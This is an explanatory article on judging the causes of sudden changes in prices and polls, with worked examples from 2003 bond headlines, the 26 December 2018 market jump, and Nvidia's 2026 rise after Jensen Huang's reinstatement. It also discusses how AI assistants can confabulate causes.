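# How AI assistants should explain sudden changes in prices, polls and metrics

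## Why a plausible story is weak evidence of a cause

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language, often after searching the web. People ask it why a number has just changed, such as a share price, a candidate's standing in the polls, or weekly sign-ups for a service. The assistant can usually establish that the number changed and that something else happened at about the same time, but it is harder to show that the event caused the change. An assistant can fail by naming a cause that the evidence doesn't support, or by withholding one that the evidence does support.

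Someone who asks "why did this fall today?" assumes that the change is real, that it has one main cause, and that someone can find that cause. Any of these assumptions may be wrong. A poll can drop two points because the pollster happened to reach different people this week, and a business can have a slow Tuesday. One check is whether the change is outside the control limits, the range within which a series normally varies. Even a real fall may be the sum of forty small causes. And if a pension fund sold a large block of shares for its own reasons, the price may have fallen because of that sale, and the fund may never tell anyone.

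If one of these assumptions fails, the right answer may be that the change has no identifiable cause, meaning that something caused it but no known event accounts for it.

### Noise, correlation, and what came first

Noise is variation in a series that no single identifiable event accounts for, such as a share slipping 0.4 percent on a day when thousands of people bought and sold it for unrelated reasons. In *Noise*, the best-known treatment of the idea in finance, the economist Fischer Black (1986) argued that a large number of small events is often a much more powerful cause than a small number of large ones. If noise and real information contribute equally to the daily variance of a share's price (the usual measure of how widely it swings), he reasoned, the price has about twice the daily variance of the underlying value. Half of the price's variance then does not reflect any news. Black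 had not measured this, and he admitted that he knew of no conventional test that would separate his views from rival ones.

Two quantities are correlated when they tend to move together. Umbrella sales and traffic jams both rise on wet days, but neither causes the other.

A post hoc explanation, made after seeing a change, attributes it to an event because the event came shortly before, as in concluding that a rooster's crow made the sun rise. Black thought that even highly trained people assume that things which often happen together cause one another, and assume it more strongly when one of them comes first. They resist this assumption in simple cases like the rooster's, but fall back into it in complicated statistical work.

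Regression to the mean, which Francis Galton worked out in the 1880s, is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A road with a record number of accidents this year will probably have fewer next year, with or without a new speed camera. The classic example is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Experienced flight instructors had noticed that a pilot they praised for a very smooth landing usually did worse on the next try, and that a pilot they berated for a rough one usually did better. They concluded that praise harms and criticism helps. But if a pilot's landings vary at random around a fixed level of skill, a landing worse than 90 percent of the pilot's usual ones will be followed by a better one about nine times in ten, whether the instructor shouts or stays silent.

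Regression to the mean invites post hoc explanations, because people often credit a recovery from an unusually bad spell to whatever happened just before it. In one story about the footballer Pelé, he gave a playing shirt to a fan, lost form, and sent a friend to get the shirt back. The friend never found it and returned instead with the shirt from Pelé's previous bad match, and Pelé's form recovered anyway.

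People can also use regression to the mean to explain away a real cause. For example, German control of Europe shrank after its wartime peak because of the Allied armies, not because extremes tend to be followed by less extreme values.

### The same capture, up and down

Nassim Taleb, a writer and former trader, coined the term "narrative fallacy" for the habit of tying facts into a causal story and then trusting that story. *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, describes how people "concoct explanations" for great surprises after the fact. A later chapter gives a smaller example from the bond market.

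One day in December 2003, after US forces had captured Saddam Hussein, Bloomberg News ran the headline "U.S. TREASURIES RISE; HUSSEIN CAPTURE MAY NOT CURB TERRORISM" at 13:01. Treasuries are US government bonds, which investors buy for safety. Their prices then slipped, as they do many times a day. At 13:31 Bloomberg ran a new headline, "U.S. TREASURIES FALL; HUSSEIN CAPTURE BOOSTS ALLURE OF RISKY ASSETS".

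Each headline makes sense on its own. If the capture will not stop terrorism, investors stay nervous and hold on to safe bonds. If it makes the world look less dangerous, they sell bonds and buy shares. Both accounts were available all along, so an editor could explain the price whichever way it moved. An event that could explain a rise and a fall equally well gives no reason to expect either.

Taleb concludes that the capture cannot be linked to both moves. That is a little too strong, since traders can interpret news one way at first and change their minds half an hour later. We can't tell from the headlines whether this happened.

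It would also have been wrong to answer that events in Iraq had no bearing on bonds. *The effects of war risk on U.S. financial markets* (2003), a Federal Reserve working paper, measured such an effect in the three months before coalition forces reached central Baghdad, using a statistical method that relies on markets swinging more at some times than at others. Increases in the risk of war raised Treasury prices, lowering their yields, and reduced share prices. War risk accounted for a considerable part of the variance in these markets. Economists could therefore estimate the link between Iraq and bond prices from months of data, but that estimate doesn't show what moved bonds between 13:01 and 13:31 on one particular day.

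### Confabulation

A journalist who supplies a cause like this is confabulating, which in psychology means giving a false account without intending to deceive. Doctors first used the term for patients with damaged memories, who filled the gaps with things that had never happened.

A famous demonstration involves people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to relieve severe epilepsy. After the operation, each hemisphere receives only what the patient sees on the opposite side of centre. The left hemisphere controls speech in most people. *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, describes an experiment he ran with Joseph LeDoux. They showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right, then asked him to pick related pictures. He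 correctly pointed to a chicken with his right hand, to match the claw, and to a shovel with his left, to match the snow.

Then the researchers asked the patient why. The speaking half of the patient's brain had received no information about snow, so "I don't know" would have been accurate. Instead, as Gazzaniga recalled in MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* (2017), the patient said "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". Gazzaniga called the mechanism responsible the interpreter, and said it is always searching for order and reason, "even when there is none".

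The same article in Scientific American describes an experiment that shows how this habit reduces accuracy. George Wolford of Dartmouth College asked people to guess whether a light would appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 80 percent of the time, in random order, so someone who always guessed "top" would be right 80 percent of the time. People looked for a pattern instead, which lowered their accuracy by 12 points, to 68 percent. Guessing "top" on a random 80 percent of tries would give the same result (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

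*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study of ordinary people rather than split-brain patients. In a shop, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have influenced them, virtually all denied it.

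In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to steer later answers. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, offering explanations like "My mother uses Tide" instead.

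Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their own choices by asking, in effect, what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by looking inward. The resulting explanation is sometimes true, but the speaker reaches it the same way as a false one and will sound just as sure. Other psychologists disputed the extent of this, and some found evidence that people do have some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also disclosed that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. Even on a cautious reading, people can give a fluent, sincere explanation without knowing the cause.

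The researchers knew what had influenced the students because they could compare them with others who had not learned the word pairs. The students explaining their own answers had only a story to rely on, with no comparison to check it against.

A confabulated cause, whether it comes from a patient, a newspaper or an AI assistant, is a cause stated as known, without intent to deceive, though the evidence does not support it. It need not contain any false facts. If an assistant had written in 2003 that Treasuries fell because Hussein had escaped, any reader could have looked that up and found it wrong. Checking facts helps much less with Bloomberg's second headline, because US forces had captured Hussein and bond prices had fallen. The unsupported part is the causal link, which Bloomberg did not state and readers inferred from the semicolon. An assistant can take both facts from reliable pages,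 cite the pages correctly, and still be wrong that one caused the other.

### How much a story should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, quantifies the problem. The strength of evidence for a claim depends on how much more often that evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

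Imagine 200 days on which a share price moved noticeably. On 100 of them a piece of news moved it, and on the other 100 it was noise. Before looking at any news, then, the chance that news was responsible on a given day is 50 percent. Now someone goes looking for a plausible story. On the days when news moved the price, they find one 95 percent of the time. On the noise days they find one 80 percent of the time, because there is always some analyst's report, rival's product or remark by a central banker to hand. That makes 95 news days with a story and 80 noise days with a story, so:

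95 / (95 + 80) = 0.54

Finding a plausible story has raised the belief from 50 percent to about 54. Most people would feel much surer. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that Taleb retells, people judged a deadly flood in America less likely than a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California, even though the first possibility includes the second. Adding a cause makes a claim easier to picture, but also less probable because the claim is narrower.

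A story is weak evidence here mainly because a searcher can find one on 80 percent of noise days. For a small company that is rarely in the news, a searcher might find one on only 20 percent of noise days, and the same calculation gives 95 / (95 + 20), or 83 percent. So a story is decent evidence when stories are scarce, which they never are for a famous company or a whole stock market.

A failed search is more informative than a successful one. Only 5 of the news days and 20 of the noise days lack a story, so if a thorough search finds nothing, the estimated probability that news moved the price should drop from 50 percent to 20 percent. An assistant that keeps searching until it finds a story, and reports only that story, omits the failed searches that were more informative.

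Better evidence can change the belief a lot. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is only one candidate cause, an event that could have produced the change but that nobody has yet tested against other possible causes. The table starts from the 54 percent that the story alone gives, and its percentages are again invented.

| Further evidence | How often it turns up if the event moved the price | How often if it did not | Belief rises from 54% to |
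|---|---|---|---|
| The price jumped within a minute or two of the news | 60% | 6% | 92% |
| Someone forecast the direction and rough size beforehand | 40% | 10% | 83% |
| A similar series, which the event should not affect, stayed still | 75% | 25% | 78% |

Timing is stronger evidence of a cause when it matches to the minute, because unrelated events often fall on the same day but rarely in the same minute. The timing gives the bond headlines little support. DW's *U.S. Forces Capture Saddam Hussein* (2003) reported that US officials confirmed the capture on Sunday, 14 December. The headlines therefore probably date from the Monday at the earliest, when the news was already a day old. Nothing about the capture itself was new at 13:01 or 13:31.

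A forecast is stronger evidence than an explanation because its author cannot adjust it to the result. *An Early Christmas* (2003), a market commentary written after Saddam Hussein's capture but before US trading began, expected American shares to gain 1 to 2 percent on the news. MoneyWeek's *Saddam Euphoria evaporates fast* reported that the Dow Jones index of large US companies rose at first and then fell back, while London's FTSE 100 closed virtually unchanged. One missed forecast does not prove that the capture had no effect on shares, but it does show that the commentator's sensible reasoning was a poor guide to that day's trading.

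Comparing similar series can help test an explanation. Japan's Nikkei index gained about 3 percent, a rise that could easily be credited to the capture. *An Early Christmas* reports that Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, which was exposed to the same news, lost 0.59 percent. The capture may still have helped Japanese shares, but anyone who thinks so needs to explain why it did not help those in Hong Kong. The check is often clearer with a single company. If its shares fall 5 percent on the day of a lawsuit and its rivals' shares fall 5 percent too, the lawsuit is probably not the reason.

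Multiplying all three rows together, which would take the belief above 99 percent, is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Often they are not. There is also usually more than one candidate cause. If an assistant finds five rival stories for one fall and treats each as 54 percent likely to be the main cause, its probabilities add up to 270 percent, when they cannot exceed 100. Taleb suspects that readers of a good detective novel make much the same mistake when they judge how likely each suspect is to be guilty.

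An assistant that does these sums will often end up with a probability rather than a verdict, and calibration is one test of whether its probabilities can be trusted. An assistant is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70 percent turn out to be true. If only 40 percent do, it is overconfident, and if 95 percent do, it is underconfident about causes it had good grounds to name. Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. If half of all candidate causes are real, an assistant that always says "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated but useless. This is one reason developers who train models to state probabilities use scoring rules that also reward distinguishing real causes from false ones. Checking calibration also requires someone to eventually learn which causes were real, which never happens for most daily price moves.

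## The stock market jump of 26 December 2018

On 26 December 2018, the first trading day after Christmas, US shares rose about 5 percent, their best day in almost ten years. The S&P 500, an index of some 500 large companies, had fallen for four trading days in a row. On Christmas Eve it had closed 7 points short of a bear market, a drop of 20 percent from a recent peak. On the 26th, all but one of its stocks rose. A rise of that size is far outside a normal day's range, so the change was clearly real, but newspapers disagreed about its cause.

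The Wall Street Journal reported that investors and traders "were left scratching their heads". The New York Times' *Stocks Bounce Back From Edge of Bear Market* credited early reports of strong holiday shopping. The Los Angeles Times' *Jingle all the way* (2018) gave three reasons: the same shopping figures, a White House adviser's assurance that Federal Reserve (US central bank) chair Jerome Powell's job was safe, and a late report that US officials would go to China for trade talks. It also mentioned a jump in oil prices and quoted a trader who attributed the rally to short covering, in which people who have bet on a fall buy shares to close their bets. The Associated Press's *Wall Street makes holiday rebound with its best day in 10 years* (Veiga, 2018) suggested that the news about Powell had mattered most.

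### Checking the holiday sales

The shopping figures came from Mastercard, which estimated that US holiday sales were 5.1 percent higher than the year before. An archive of the New York Times article shows how the explanation developed during the day. Prices at first swung between small gains and small losses. By early afternoon the S&P 500 was up a little over 2.5 percent, and The New York Times was already crediting the sales figures and oil, and reporting the assurance about Powell. The rise nearly doubled by the close, but the list of causes hardly changed. The final text added that President Trump had refrained from attacking the Federal Reserve that day, and that light holiday trading had probably exaggerated the move.

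Reuters' *Dow notches record point surge in dramatic rebound* reported that the S&P's retailing index rose 7.4 percent, 2.4 percentage points more than the S&P 500. That gap is a rough version of an abnormal return, which is a price change minus the change that the wider market's move would predict. But Facebook, Apple, Netflix and Google's parent company, none of which runs department stores, each rose at least 6.4 percent. The sales figures probably explain some of the retailers' extra gain, but not why nearly all other stocks rose.

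The official retail sales figures came out seven weeks later. The Los Angeles Times' *Stocks falter, hurt by surprisingly weak retail sales* (2019) reported that sales had fallen 1.2 percent in December, the biggest monthly drop since September 2009. A retail trade group said holiday sales had grown 2.9 percent, less than expected. The S&P 500 fell 0.3 percent that day.

The market fell only slightly in February when official figures showed weak Christmas sales, which makes it harder to believe that good news about those sales alone moved the whole market by 5 percent in December. The comparison is imperfect, since the official figures were two months old, retailers had already warned of a weak season, and some analysts doubted the data because a government shutdown had delayed their collection. Traders in December could also act only on the figures they had. The trade group listed turmoil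 in the stock market among the things that had put shoppers off, so falling share prices may have reduced sales to some extent.

Another possible cause was buying by pension funds that had nothing to do with news. Wells Fargo strategists estimated that company pension funds needed to move about $64 billion into shares before the end of the year, as The Wealth Advisor reported. Shares had fallen while bonds had not, so the funds had to buy shares to restore their usual mix of the two. Fortune's *$60 Billion Pension Fund Buying Spree Spurred Thursday’s Stock Market Rebound* (2018) reported a similar estimate from the same bank as an explanation for the day after the jump, when the S&P 500 fell as much as 2.8 percent and then finished 0.9 percent up. The bank's analyst thought that thin trading had made each dollar move prices more than usual. Such buying would fit a rise in almost every share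 on a quiet day. But these are estimates of what the funds needed to buy, not records of what they bought on 26 December.

By the end of that week, an assistant could fairly have answered that no known event explained most of the rise. It could have added that the sales figures had probably helped retailers, and that the assurance about Powell and the pension funds' buying were possible causes. Journalists had the material for such an answer. Fortune's *Bear Market Kept at Bay as Stocks Climb From Lows* (2018) quoted a fund executive, Sean O'Hara, who called the moves of both days "hard to explain", and also listed three things that investors had cheered on the Wednesday.

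### A century of next-day explanations

One confusing day can't show how reliable such explanations usually are. In their working paper *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021, revised 2025), Baker, Bloom and colleagues use 26 December as an example of a day that was hard to explain, and compare it with every other large move since 1900. They found that the US market rose or fell by at least 2.5 percent on 1,179 days up to the end of 2023, or 3.5 percent of all trading days. Their full collection has 8,049 moves from the US and 18 other countries.

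For each US move, the researchers and a large team of students, more than 45 people in all, looked up the next day's reports in six leading newspapers. They sorted each journalist's explanation into one of 17 categories, which included news about the economy, company earnings, central bank policy, war, and "unknown". To take part, the students had to study a long guide, attend two half-day training sessions and pass a test on 50 articles that the researchers had already sorted. Most US moves received eight to ten separate readings.

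The readers also scored the journalist's confidence from 1 to 3. A flat statement that bad earnings had made the market fall scored 3. If an article listed several causes without ranking them, the readers treated the first as the main one. This rule is reasonable, but it gives some weight to the order in which the journalist listed the causes. Throughout, the readers recorded the journalist's opinion rather than their own. The results therefore measure newspapers' explanations, which are only indirect evidence of the actual causes.

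The newspaper accounts gave no identifiable reason on 17 percent of the 1,179 days. That share has fallen from about 35 percent to about 10 percent over the past 90 years. Baker and colleagues attribute the decline to better economic statistics, cheaper information and more professional financial reporting. A sceptic could reply that journalists have just become more willing to name a cause.

The table shows how often two readers of reports about the same day chose the same main category, which helps to decide between these views.

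| Which reports the two people read | 1900–1979 | 1980–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the Wall Street Journal | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Both in the same newspaper, whichever it was | 71.3% | 74.2% |
| In any of the newspapers | 45.9% | 58.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.6% | 18.6% |

Agreement across newspapers rose by 12 points, while the agreement expected by chance rose by 6. It rose from 38 percent to 49 percent when measured as a fraction of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. This suggests that part of the improvement is real, because if journalists had only become bolder, different newspapers would have no reason to agree more.

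The table also separates two sources of disagreement. Since 1980, two people reading the same newspaper have disagreed roughly a quarter of the time, because some articles are unclear and some causes fall between categories. Agreement is another 16 percentage points lower across different newspapers, mainly because the newspapers gave different reasons. Even when newspapers agree, their explanations are not fully independent, because they buy reports from the same agencies and call the same analysts. The Los Angeles Times drew on the Associated Press for its article of 26 December, which quoted the trader Michael Antonelli on short covering. Bloomberg's coverage the next day also featured him.

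Baker and colleagues combined agreement, confidence, ease of reading and the share of readings that found any reason into a single clarity score, with the average over the whole period set to zero. The market's rise on 18 April 2001, after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut interest rates, scored 1.68. The jump of 26 December 2018 baffled traders quoted in the Wall Street Journal, but it scored −0.03, making it about as clear as the average large move since 1900, though less clear than most of the recent ones.

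Journalists explain large moves much more often than small ones. Between 1945 and 2019, their accounts gave no reason for 9.6 percent of moves above 2.5 percent. The researchers also checked 389 moves between 2.0 and 2.5 percent, and 17.2 percent of those had no explanation. In a small random sample of ordinary days, the figure was 43 percent.

It makes sense that explanations become scarcer as moves get smaller, because more of the small moves are noise. It is more worrying that the newspaper still gave a reason on 57 percent of those ordinary days, when the market had done nothing unusual. Some of those reasons will have been right, since small moves can have clear causes too. But the great majority of days on which someone might ask why the market moved are ordinary, and nobody has checked how many of those explanations should be believed.

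### How much of the movement news can account for

Economists doubted such explanations well before 2018. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 lost 20 percent without any news that seemed to warrant it. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) used three approaches to examine whether that crash was an exception.

They began with economic statistics. They took seven monthly series, including dividends, industrial production, interest rates and inflation, and forecast each one from the past values of all seven. They treated the forecast errors as news. From 1926 to 1985, this news accounted for about a fifth of the variance in monthly share returns. Traders may learn of economic changes before the statistics appear, so the three economists also tried adding the figures for the following two months. That raised the share to between 29 and 39 percent, depending on how much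 history they included. Even this may overstate the effect of economic news, because a fall in share prices can itself slow the economy in the months that follow.

Statistics leave out wars and elections, so the economists next collected 49 major world events between 1941 and 1987. They chose events likely to have moved the market. Each had led the front page of the New York Times, and the paper's business section had reported that it affected investors. On these days the market moved by 1.46 percent on average, up or down, compared with 0.56 percent on all days. Shares fell 6.62 percent on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, and 4.37 percent after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But they rose only 0.11 percent when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and 0.29 percent when the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, both smaller moves than on an average day.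 Since few days bring news on this scale, the economists concluded that such events can't account for most of the variation that statistics leave unexplained.

Finally, they listed the 50 largest daily moves since 1946 beside the New York Times's explanation for each. Some had an obvious cause, such as the outbreak of the Korean War. For others, the newspaper had no explanation. When shares fell 6.73 percent on 3 September 1946, it found "no basic reason for the assault on prices". In November 1982 it reported that analysts were "at a loss" to explain a late surge. On most of the remaining days, the economists judged that the news the newspaper cited was not especially important.

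That judgement is the weakest part of the argument, since there is no agreed scale for how much a piece of news should move the market. Traders may also have known something that the economists didn't. Cutler and colleagues answered that news big enough to move the whole market would almost certainly have appeared in official statistics or the press. They suggested instead that investors sometimes change their minds about facts they already know. They also thought that many investors treat the price as a guide to what a share is worth, and so don't trade against the change when someone else's orders move it. A modest amount of buying or selling can then move prices a long way, which is how pension funds might have lifted the market in December 2018.

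Baker and colleagues reexamined the same 50 days. Their main category matched the cause in the earlier list 65 percent of the time. The match was 80 percent on the 32 days with above-average clarity and 38 percent on the other 18. Both lists include 22 October 1987, when shares fell 3.9 percent three days after the crash. The New York Times had cited an Iranian attack on a Kuwaiti oil terminal, falling markets overseas and analysts' gloomy predictions, but Baker and colleagues class the cause as unknown.

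In 2013 Bradford Cornell of the California Institute of Technology repeated the exercise for the 50 largest moves between 1988 and 2012. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, he found only a few days whose news could justify revaluing every company in the country by 5 to 10 percent, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the announcement of government support for banks in October 2008. He also noticed that the big moves came in clusters. Fourteen of the 50 fell on pairs of consecutive days, and in all but one of these pairs the second move reversed the first. If a rise reflects a new view of companies' long-term profits, it is strange for investors to abandon that view the next day.

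Cornell thought the mystery had deepened since the 1980s, whereas Baker and colleagues find that explanations have become clearer. Both can be right, because they measured different things. Baker and colleagues studied whether journalists could identify a trigger, and they say they did not study whether the size of a move fitted the news, which was Cornell's question. A disappointing jobs report may well set off a 3 percent fall even if a sober reading would justify only half a percent. An assistant that says the report "caused" the fall is then right about the trigger but does not explain most of the fall's size.

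Researchers may also miss the news behind some price moves because they measure news poorly. In *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2013) used software to pick out reports that were relevant to a company, instead of counting every mention of it. They found that company news mattered more than earlier work had suggested. Extreme moves in a company's shares tended to continue when there was relevant news and to reverse when there was none. These results concern single companies, for which relevant news is easier to define than for a whole market. Still, an assistant explaining a jump some days later can check whether it has reversed, since a jump that has reversed is less likely to have come from lasting news.

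### Evidence that journalists are often right

Baker and colleagues also tested the newspapers' explanations against events that did not depend on a journalist's opinion. Since 1994, large moves that journalists attributed to central bank policy have been much more common around the Federal Reserve's meetings on interest rates. Such moves occur on about 0.5% of all trading days, but their frequency is about 3.5 percentage points higher on the last day of a meeting and the day after. They are no more common after elections or releases of economic data. Moves that journalists attributed to elections also cluster after elections, and those they attributed to the economy are somewhat more common on days when the government publishes jobs or price figures.

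We would expect this pattern if the journalists were right, but the test can't rule out the post hoc mistake, because a journalist who blamed every jump on the most recent meeting would produce much the same pattern.

A second test looked at which industries moved. If a newspaper says that shares rose because the government looked more likely to rescue the banks, bank shares should have risen more than the rest. On days when the explanation implied an exaggerated reaction from banks, their shares did move more than the market, by an extra 80 percent or so of the market's move. Across all industries with a clear prediction, the extra movement in the expected direction was about 55 percent. There were too few cases to give a clear result for defence companies alone. This is better evidence than the calendar, but a journalist writing after the close can see that bank shares have soared and choose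 an explanation to fit.

Journalists explain a market move before they can know how turbulent the next two weeks will be, so that later turbulence can be used to test whether their explanations are informative. Baker and colleagues found that the market was calmer after moves that newspapers had attributed to central bank policy than after other large moves. Over the next ten trading days, the difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, where one standard deviation is the typical variation in turbulence between such periods. The difference remained after they allowed for the size and direction of the move and for how turbulent the market had been beforehand. So the explanations contain information that the price change alone does not. This doesn't prove that they identify the cause, because a central bank's decision could calm traders for two weeks without having caused that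 day's jump.

Together these tests make it very unlikely that financial journalists pick their reasons at random. They support the categories on average, but they don't confirm the reason given for any one day. To use invented numbers, if newspapers credited the central bank with 100 large moves and it really caused 60 of them, those 100 days would still cluster around its meetings, and calmer weeks would still tend to follow. The averages would not show which 40 explanations were wrong.

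Timing is much more useful for explaining a single day's move. On 18 April 2001 the market jumped more than 3 percent after the surprise rate cut, and an explanation of that rise should have named the cut as the cause. Baker and colleagues measured how much of each day's movement fell within its busiest 15 minutes, and found that more concentrated moves tended to have clearer explanations. The link is loose, and many moves with clear explanations don't happen in a single jump. On 26 December 2018, prices wavered and then climbed for hours, so the timing doesn't point to any one of the proposed reasons.

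### What a model would learn from these articles

A language model learns to write by predicting text, so one trained on a century of market reports would learn when journalists admit that they don't know why prices moved. Its explanations would be roughly right, since it would write "unknown" more often for small moves than for large ones and would name the cause of the 2001 rally without hedging. Journalists' hedging is also informative, because they tend to be more confident when a move has an obvious trigger.

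However, the model would probably answer "unknown" too rarely. If it copied the newspapers exactly, it would still give a reason for 57 percent of ordinary days. Training on this text rewards the model for predicting what a journalist wrote, whether or not the journalist was right. A journalist with a column to fill has an incentive to offer a plausible cause regardless of the evidence.

The Wall Street Journal's admission about 26 December came in the third paragraph, and Baker and colleagues note that journalists commonly put their less certain explanations further down. A model that learned mostly from headlines and opening sentences, or an assistant that read only the top of each search result, would miss many of these admissions.

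Comparing newspapers would help. Since 1980, two readings of reports about the same large move have agreed on the type of cause only 58 percent of the time. An assistant that reads one article and is 95 percent sure of its explanation is therefore overconfident even about whether the next newspaper will give the same type of cause, let alone whether that cause is right. Reading four or five articles about the 26 December jump would have revealed the disagreement.

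Developers could also train a model on the readers' scores, not just the articles, so that it learned to recognise an unclear day. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that their attempts to automate the sorting had had limited success, and that language models could not yet draw such fine distinctions. Models have improved a great deal since, and the human readings can still be used to test them. But the readings record how clear a cause seemed to journalists the next morning, so a model that matched them perfectly would repeat any mistakes the journalists shared.

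Newspapers also leave out most unexplained moves. Few editors will print a report that a medium-sized company's shares fell 1 percent for no known reason. People often ask assistants about moves like this, and a model trained on newspapers will have seen very few examples of the honest answer, which is that the cause is unknown.

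## Nvidia's jump on 23 November 2026

On Monday 23 November 2026, the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the company's shares rose 31.5 percent. The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported that this was the shares' biggest daily gain since May 2003. Huang, a co-founder, had resigned on 12 November after reports about his personal conduct that also raised national-security concerns.

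An assistant can confidently name Huang's return as a cause of this rise, whereas it could not name a cause with the same confidence for the whole market's jump in December 2018. It should be less certain about how much of the 31.5 percent gain came from his return, because most other shares rose too. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) gave the S&P 500's gain as 4.73 percent.

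### When the price moved

Part of the rise probably came before the news about Huang. *Stock futures rebound as battered AI, chip stocks rally after sell-off* (Betz, 2026) reported on Fox Business that Nvidia and other AI shares were recovering from a terrible week. Fox last updated the page at 8:46 a.m. New York time, and neither the headline nor the summary mentioned Huang. By 9:11, 19 minutes before the stock exchange opened, StockAnalysis.com had published *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, stock jumps 30% premarket* (2026), which reported that Nvidia was up 31 percent.

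The announcement therefore probably came between 8:46 and 9:11, unless Fox was slow to add it. Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) gives the same order of events, with futures (contracts that trade before the exchange opens) already indicating a rise when the news about Huang arrived. An assistant would need the time stamp on Nvidia's press release and a record of early-morning trades to find the exact minute.

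Nvidia's shares closed at almost exactly their 9:11 price. That makes it hard to attribute the jump to anything that came out later, such as S&P Global's monthly survey of business activity, which is normally published at 9:45.

### An event study, step by step

Economists use an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. They start by choosing an estimation window, a run of ordinary trading days (often 100 to 250) that ends before the news could have affected the price. From those days they work out how the share usually moves with the market, by fitting a straight line:

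expected return = alpha + beta × market return

Beta is how many percentage points the share tends to move when the market moves by one. Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move at all. On the day of the news, the economists subtract the expected return from the actual one to get the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

They then compare the result with the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns during the estimation window, which shows how much those returns usually vary. An abnormal return of 2 percent would be unusual for an electricity company with a stable share price, but Nvidia's shares often move that much.

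Google Finance listed Nvidia's beta as 2.22 in mid-October, four weeks before Huang resigned. Alpha is normally a small fraction of a percent per day, so we can treat it as zero. With the S&P 500 up 4.73 percent, the expected return was 2.22 × 4.73, or 10.5 percent, which leaves an abnormal return of 21.0 percent. Data services often calculate beta from years of monthly returns. A proper estimate from daily returns would be somewhat different, but even a beta of 3 would leave an abnormal return of 17 percent.

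*NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*, an online price history, gave the annualized volatility of Nvidia's shares over the year to 21 August as 36.66 percent. Dividing that by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a usual daily spread of 2.3 percent. The abnormal return was about nine times that. The 2.3 percent includes swings that Nvidia shared with the market, so the spread of its abnormal returns alone would be smaller, and the jump even more unusual.

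The shares had become much more volatile by November, though, so using the spread from the calm months before August makes the jump look more unusual than it was. Even if the daily spread had tripled to about 7 percent, the abnormal return would still have been three times that spread.

### Taking Nvidia out of the index

Subtracting the S&P 500's rise removes some of the effect that the event study is meant to measure, because Nvidia is a large part of the index and its own jump helped to lift it. According to the Associated Press, only two companies had more influence on the index that morning.

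Xinhua reported that Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in value and ended the day close to $4 trillion, so it must have started near $3 trillion. Assume that all the companies in the index were together worth about $60 trillion. Nvidia was then 5 percent of the index, and the rest of the index rose by:

(4.73 − 0.05 × 31.48) / 0.95 = 3.3 percent

| What to subtract | Expected return for Nvidia | Abnormal return | Multiple of the usual 2.3% spread |
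|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 31.5% | 14 |
| The S&P 500 (up 4.73%) | 10.5% | 21.0% | 9 |
| The S&P 500 without Nvidia (up about 3.3%) | 7.4% | 24.1% | 10 |

Assuming a weight of 4 or 6 percent instead of 5 changes the abnormal return by less than a percentage point. Strictly, we should also recalculate beta against an index without Nvidia, which would probably lower beta a little and raise the abnormal return further.

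Removing Nvidia's own contribution still doesn't solve the whole problem, because the news also lifted other companies. CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents out access to them, rose 22.3 percent, and an index of chipmakers rose 14 percent. Although comparing a company with its rivals is usually a good check, subtracting the rivals' gains here would make Huang's return look less important than it was, because news about who runs Nvidia also affects the industry that depends on it.

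A better baseline would be the price of S&P 500 futures just before the announcement. If they had been up 1 percent, say, Nvidia's stock would probably have risen about 2.2 percent without the news, and the news would account for about 29 points of the rise. The true figure is probably between 21 and 31 points.

### Why the attribution is strong

The board had turned down Huang's offer less than a week before it announced his return, so the news surprised most investors, but it can't have surprised all of them. *Back by popular demand* (Almazora, 2026) described pressure on the board from President Trump, Elon Musk and investors, and a petition with 206,000 signatures. Some traders had probably begun to bet on a return, in which case the jump was smaller than the return's full value to shareholders. For example, if traders had thought his return 20 percent likely, the price already included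 a fifth of the effect, and a jump of 24 percent would be the other four-fifths of a total of about 30 percent.

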